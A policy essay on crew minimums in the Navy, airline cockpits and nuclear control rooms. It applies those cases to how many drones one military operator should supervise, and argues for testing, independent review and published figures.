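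But crew size is connected to two of the causes that investigators did name, because smaller crews work longer hours and have less time to train. According to the safety board, the McCain's bridge team had averaged less than five hours' sleep in the previous day. The captain had delayed bringing a fuller, more experienced team to the bridge until six in the morning, partly so that people could rest. The collision happened at 5.24. Fatigue had contributed to the ship having fewer people on watch in a busy strait.

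Another possible explanation is the design of the controls rather than the size of the crew. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy first blamed the McCain's crew, and that later investigations found faults in the navigation software. It quotes the Navy's own review on the tendency of designers "to add automation" without considering operators who had trained on older equipment. On this reading, the services bought software badly in both the Patriot and McCain cases, and a larger crew would have faced the same confusing screen. That is probably right about the transfer of steering, but it doesn't explain why the Navy had not taught the crew how to use the screen.

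Accountability reached higher up the chain of command than it did after the Kabul strike. The Navy dismissed the vice admiral who commanded the fleet in the region, and the McCain's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The penalties were for how the ships and the fleet were run in 2017, and none went to the people who had set crew sizes more than ten years earlier.

### The repair and the shortage that remained

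The Navy cancelled the existing risk plans and gave a more senior commander the authority to approve new ones. It set up a group in Japan to check ships' readiness independently of the fleet that used them, ordered watch schedules that allowed regular sleep, and decided to replace the touchscreen throttles with physical ones. Congress limited how long a ship may be based abroad.

Congress also now requires the Navy to notify the defence committees when a ship has less than 90% of the sailors it needs, or less than 87% when their skills and seniority are taken into account. A notification does not stop the ship from sailing, but it means somebody outside the Navy learns of the shortage, which didn't happen with the old risk plans.

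GAO reported in 2021 that in November 2020 ships had 15% fewer enlisted sailors than they needed, up from 8% four years earlier. Only about 14% of the surface officers it surveyed were getting enough sleep. In 2024 it reported that the Navy's carriers, surface ships and attack submarines were almost 14,000 enlisted sailors short as of November 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the executive officers who answered its survey said the lack of people made repairs at sea difficult. Officials had abandoned the policy of cutting crews after two disasters and with congressional attention, but six years later it was still leaving ships short of people, partly because the Navy could not recruit enough.

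GAO also objected that the Navy reported its staffing by comparing the sailors on board with the posts it had funded, not with the posts each ship required. Suppose a destroyer needs 300 sailors, the budget pays for 270, and 255 are aboard. The Navy's measure would put its staffing at 94%, and GAO's would put it at 85%. A drone force could likewise make its staffing look better by reporting the share of funded, rather than required, operator posts it had filled.

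### What carries over to supervising weapons

The closest parallel is the delay between savings and harm. A smaller crew or a shorter course saves money in the first year, but the harm may appear much later and under another heading, such as repairs, accidents or friendly fire. Twelve years passed between the end of the Gulf War and the Patriot shootdowns, and around fifteen between the new workweek and the collisions. A service that raised the number of drones per operator could have several good years before anyone saw a reason to reverse the decision.

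The Navy's hours are a weaker guide to drone operators' work. A destroyer's crew maintains, cleans, cooks and stands watch, so when it loses sailors, everyone left has more work. A drone operator mainly judges what a screen shows, and the harm comes when too many judgments fall in the same few minutes. Patriot crews' work is more similar, but they had to decide within a minute or less because of how fast missiles arrive. An operator watching a road usually has longer, unless there are too many drones to watch.

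The largest difference is whether anyone discovers the mistake. When a destroyer hits a tanker, the ship is visibly damaged, the dead sailors' families want answers, and an independent board can investigate. The Patriot inquiries had similar advantages. British investigators of the Tornado shootdown had the wreckage, the data recorder, and witness statements from both armies. The dead were identified, and their own government wanted an explanation. If the same battery had destroyed an unidentified aircraft over enemy territory, the crew might have recorded a successful engagement.

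An operator who approves a strike in two seconds leaves no comparable trace. If the target was lawful, the lack of thought did no visible harm. If the target was a farmer, the record may list him as a fighter, and people who know otherwise may have no way to report it. Near misses are also harder to see. When two ships pass too close, both crews know it, but an operator who approves a wrong target that the weapon then misses may never learn of the mistake. The Navy had warnings from auditors, measured work hours and expired certificates, and still waited until 17 people had died to act. For weapons, equivalent warnings would have to come from sources such as tests with planted errors and recorded decision times, and a force has to start collecting that data before an accident.

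## Crew minimums in airline cockpits and nuclear control rooms

The Navy decides how many sailors its own destroyers need, so it can also lower the number. For airlines and nuclear power plants, an outside regulator sets the minimum crew, and a company that wants fewer people has to persuade the regulator first. Smaller crews would save companies in both industries money, but the minimums have fallen slowly over the decades, after long arguments about evidence.

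### From three people in the cockpit to two

In 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, required any transport aircraft certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The rule was easy to enforce, but an aircraft's weight is a poor guide to its crew's workload. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the rule for new designs in 1965, according to McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf's *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981). Manufacturers instead had to show that their proposed crew could fly each new type safely, given each member's workload.

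Testing thus came to determine the minimum crew, which can differ between aircraft. But once the FAA has certified a type for two people, an airline needs the agency's permission to fly it with one.

Manufacturers soon used the new rule, and the FAA certified the DC-9 for two people in 1965 and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Unions kept a third person in some 737 cockpits for years. In 1970 federal arbitrators told United Air Lines to fly its 737s with three people throughout the next union contract, and three other airlines followed. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977 and accepted two-person crews in 1979. For about a decade, labour contracts set a higher minimum than the law did, and that minimum ended one airline at a time.

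The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, which the FAA certified for a cockpit crew of two in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. An agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, and President Reagan appointed a task force three days later.

### What the 1981 task force found

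Its three members were a NASA pilot, an Air Force general and John McLucas, who had headed both the FAA and the Air Force. They had 120 days to do their work. They flew as observers in airline cockpits and held ten days of public hearings, three of them for rebuttals.

Supporters of the third crew member said that workload could overwhelm two people in bad conditions, that one pilot might fall ill, and that a third lookout helped avoid collisions. Opponents said that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with nothing to do becomes bored and distracts the others.

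The task force tested the claims against 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
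| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews do better in the first three rows and worse in the last. The figures imply that the average flight lasted about 1.8 hours with a three-person crew and 0.9 hours with a two-person crew, so measuring by the hour favours the larger crews. The task force thought departures were the better measure, because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it.

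McLucas and colleagues concluded that two- and three-person crews had "statistically indistinguishable safety records". They rejected Boeing's claim that the data showed two-person crews were safer. They also rejected an ALPA analysis that favoured three, because it counted turboprops, which had a higher rate of crew-related accidents, among the two-person aircraft. Both sides could make these arguments, and the task force could check them, because a federal agency investigated accidents and kept the records.

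The third crew member did have some value. When three-person crews reported near-collisions in which someone saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third crew member saw it first in 37% of cases. Reports in the same system also suggested that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often. The task force gave these reports little weight because pilots submitted them voluntarily, nobody verified them, and they did not directly record crew size. That was defensible, but it meant the best evidence for a third crew member did not affect the task force's conclusion.

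The task force decided unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. It expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. It also told the FAA to improve its tests, for instance by using ordinary airline pilots to judge workload.

Nobody could repeat the comparison for long, because three-person jets gradually left passenger service. The safety record since then is very good. In ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), the union's president writes that the United States had been in its safest period in aviation history for more than 15 years, and partly credits having at least two pilots on the flight deck. Seven months later, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Better engines, collision warnings and training also helped, so the record does not prove that removing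 the third person made flying safer, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear that two would be too few.

### One pilot at the controls while the other sleeps

Manufacturers have since proposed going below two pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Single-pilot operations, in which one pilot is alone in the cockpit for the whole flight, would come later.

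Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault Aviation advocated the first of these in Europe. It would let airlines send two pilots on some long flights that now need three or four, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, which cites Reuters and also mentions a pilot shortage. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner, so the manufacturers needed the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to change those rules.

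EASA commissioned a study from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, brought together its literature reviews, interviews, survey and simulator experiments. The test was whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. They found several obstacles:

- **Illness.** In an earlier simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The sensors the researchers examined were less accurate than a human colleague.
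- **Waking up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after sleep. The trial procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found that hard to follow when something had gone wrong.
- **Checking.** One pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake stood until the resting pilot returned.
- **The toilet.** The pilot at the controls must stay strapped in for a rest period of up to 150 minutes. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

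Not all the experiments went against the proposal. In one, the researchers found no effect of grogginess on crew performance after an interrupted rest, and crews handled an engine fire as well as they did without the interruption. But the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started.

The researchers concluded that equal safety with one pilot in cruise "can currently not be demonstrated", which was enough to stop the proposal even though they had not shown that the practice is dangerous. The manufacturers had not supplied details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

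Rutten and colleagues also doubted the savings. European law limits pilots' duty hours, and unless EASA relaxed those limits as well, they expected no economic benefit, only the cost of new equipment, procedures and training. A company that wants to cut the crew on long flights therefore needs changes to both the crew minimum and the duty-hour limits, and it must defend each change.

### Where the proposal stood in 2026

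In January 2025, before the study appeared, EASA moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study, EASA said its rulemaking would focus on "smart cockpit" technology, such as alertness monitoring, on two-pilot flights. Any later move to smaller crews would depend on data from those flights. Airlines would thus test the second pilot's replacement while that pilot was still there to catch its errors. A military could do the same with software meant to let one operator handle more drones.

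Pilots' unions welcomed the result but did not treat it as final. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argued in a paper for the assembly of the UN's civil aviation agency that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. ALPA, the American union, warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews had not ended. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* attributes that pressure simply to a wish to cut costs. ALPA has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and it was wrong, or at least too cautious, about the DC-9-80, but this time a regulator's own study supports it.

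In one respect the American rules became stricter. Since 29 September 2026 the FAA has required two pilots on several models of Cessna Citation, a small business jet (Htin 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The FAA had certified these models for two pilots but had allowed some operators to fly them with one. Exemptions can hollow out a numerical minimum, as the Navy's waivers hollowed out its certifications. The FAA did not need the flights itself, which probably made its exemptions easier to withdraw.

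### Reactor operators and the NuScale crew

American nuclear plants have a minimum number of operators because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, published a rule setting how many licensed operators must be on shift at all times. The NRC based the numbers on several studies of control room staffing and made them a condition of every operating licence.

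The rule sets minimum crews in a table. A site with one running reactor needs two senior operators, who supervise, and two operators. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators. The table has no entry for a control room with more than two reactors.

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a plant in which up to 12 small reactors would share one control room. Labour is a large part of its commercial case, and the company aims to keep staff costs below the nuclear industry average (Reuters Events, *NuScale targets SMR staff costs below nuclear industry average*). In September 2015 it proposed six licensed operators for all 12 reactors, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023).

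| Arrangement | Reactors | Licensed operators | Reactors per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC table, one reactor | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| NRC table, two reactors in one control room | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| NuScale's 2015 proposal | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| NuScale's 2020 plan | 12 | 3 | 4 |

This closely resembles the question of drones per operator, and the increase is steep. The NRC replied that NuScale's proposal did not meet the rule and that the company "must" submit an adequate technical basis for it.

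The work started with task analysis, in which engineers list what operators have to notice, decide and do in each situation and estimate the effort involved. Task analysis and staffing are two of the twelve subjects in the NRC's review of how people will work with a new reactor. The company then had to show in a simulator that real crews could do those tasks. The NRC wrote a checklist for the trials in advance, and its staff were to verify that the company controlled the test conditions, used observers and put crews under high workload (NRC, 2016).

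The trials took place over two weeks in August 2016. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NuScale built three scenarios around the events with the highest workload and the greatest risk, including some that affected several reactors at once. Two crews separately went through all three scenarios while licensed operators and human factors engineers watched, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks.

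Two crews and three scenarios make only six runs. Even if all six succeeded and counted as independent trials, the results could not rule out a true failure rate as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Such a trial can show that a small crew can cope, but not how reliably. Much of the case had to rest on the design, which gives operators less to do in an emergency.

In January 2023 the NRC certified NuScale's design with its own staffing requirement in place of the general table. NuScale had already proposed a smaller crew in a 2020 plan, which cut the crew to three and, according to NuScale, dropped the separate shift technical advisor. American plants added this advisor after Three Mile Island so that someone with engineering knowledge could assess an accident without also having to run the controls. NuScale justified the change by citing its better displays, fewer required operator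 actions and the higher qualifications of modern supervisors. The NRC's staff accepted the plan as a basis on which a plant owner could request an exemption.

No commercial NuScale plant has operated yet, so the trials cannot be checked against operating experience. The loss of the adviser may be the more important cut. In the Uruzgan strike, the people who saw the children were analysts with no controls to operate.

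The public could not see all the evidence either. NuScale asked the NRC to withhold the full version of its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) as proprietary and supplied an edited one for publication, so outsiders had to rely on the NRC to review the rest carefully.

### Who has to prove what

In both industries, if the evidence is incomplete, the existing crew minimum stays in force until whoever wants a smaller crew convinces a regulator. Airbus and Dassault could not convince regulators, so airliners still have two pilots in cruise. NuScale persuaded its regulator to allow a smaller control room crew.

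Under an undefined standard such as the one in Directive 3000.09, the burden of proof tends to fall instead on those who object to a change. If a service gives each operator more drones, objectors have to show that human judgment has suffered, and the increase stays if nobody has measured the effect.

A numerical minimum can still be lowered, and sometimes it should be. If the 80,000-pound rule had survived, airlines would be paying for flight engineers on aircraft that no longer need them. The task force thought safety improvements would have to come from other measures, and urged the FAA to give its highest priority to keeping aircraft apart. A numerical minimum is useful because lowering it requires a decision that people can see and dispute.

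Union pressure accounts for some of the resistance to smaller cockpit crews. ALPA got its presidential task force by threatening a walkout, and the third seat in the 737 came from union contracts when the law required only two people. But NuScale had no running plants, so it had no operators who could strike and no accident record to answer for. It still had to prove its case, which suggests that a numerical minimum and an independent regulator can work without union pressure.

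### What is missing when a military supervises itself

No outside body certifies how many drones an operator may supervise. The services write the requirement, buy the weapon, run most of the tests and fly the missions. The Pentagon's test office is independent of the services but not of the Secretary, who halved it. Congress and its auditors are outside the Pentagon, but they usually examine decisions after they are made and do not license crews. The gap is old. According to the chronology by McLucas and colleagues, the first large American jet airliners had to carry three people in the cockpit, while the military versions omitted the third position.

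Drone crews cannot organise as airline pilots do, because American law bars unions from bargaining for service members. An operator with too many screens to watch can complain to a superior or an inspector general, or leave when the term of service ends. Few people would want drone crews to strike in wartime, but without a union nobody has the money and lawyers to challenge the service's figures, as ALPA challenged Boeing's.

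Drone researchers also lack published data. The task force could sort accidents by crew size because it knew which aircraft flew with two people and how often. To do the same for drones, researchers would need the number of strikes, the number of mistaken ones, and how many vehicles each operator was controlling at the time, and no military publishes these figures.

The risk also falls on different people. The task force observed that airline and manufacturer executives and their families fly on the aircraft their companies operate or build. Passengers can choose another airline, and they vote in the country that regulates it. People near a drone's target can usually do neither, and the operator may be thousands of miles away. Militaries bear some of the risk when their weapons endanger friendly troops, as Patriot did.

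### The argument from wartime need

Defenders of military self-regulation have a serious argument that enforcing crew minimums may be more dangerous in war than in civilian industries. An airliner without enough pilots stays on the ground and a reactor without enough operators shuts down, which is expensive but safe. Grounding the drones of a unit under attack may get its own soldiers killed. A rule that favours the larger crew until someone justifies a smaller one is based on the assumption that waiting is harmless, which may not be true in war.

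Speed is another difficulty. More than seven years passed between NuScale's first staffing proposal and the certification of its design, while an enemy can change its drones and jammers within months. Secrecy is also a difficulty, because a military that published the largest number of targets an operator can check in an hour would tell an enemy roughly how many decoys to send.

The first point is strong for a battery facing incoming missiles but weak for a planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow. It also applies less to deciding how many operators to train, which a service does years before the battle. As for speed, NuScale's staffing trials took two weeks and came less than a year after its proposal. Most of the seven years were spent on the rest of the reactor. Secrecy is a reason to keep the results from the public, but not from a reviewer with a security clearance,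 and the NRC read the report that NuScale kept confidential.

War does not always lead to smaller crews either. During the Second World War the American military added a flight engineer to its four-engine transports to make repairs at remote airfields. The airlines removed the position when they bought the aircraft after the war.

A minimum could also allow for emergencies, as American flight rules already do. A pilot in command may break any of those rules as far as an emergency requires, and must explain it in writing if the FAA asks. A commander under attack could likewise be allowed to exceed a tested number of drones per operator, with a report afterwards to someone outside the chain of command.
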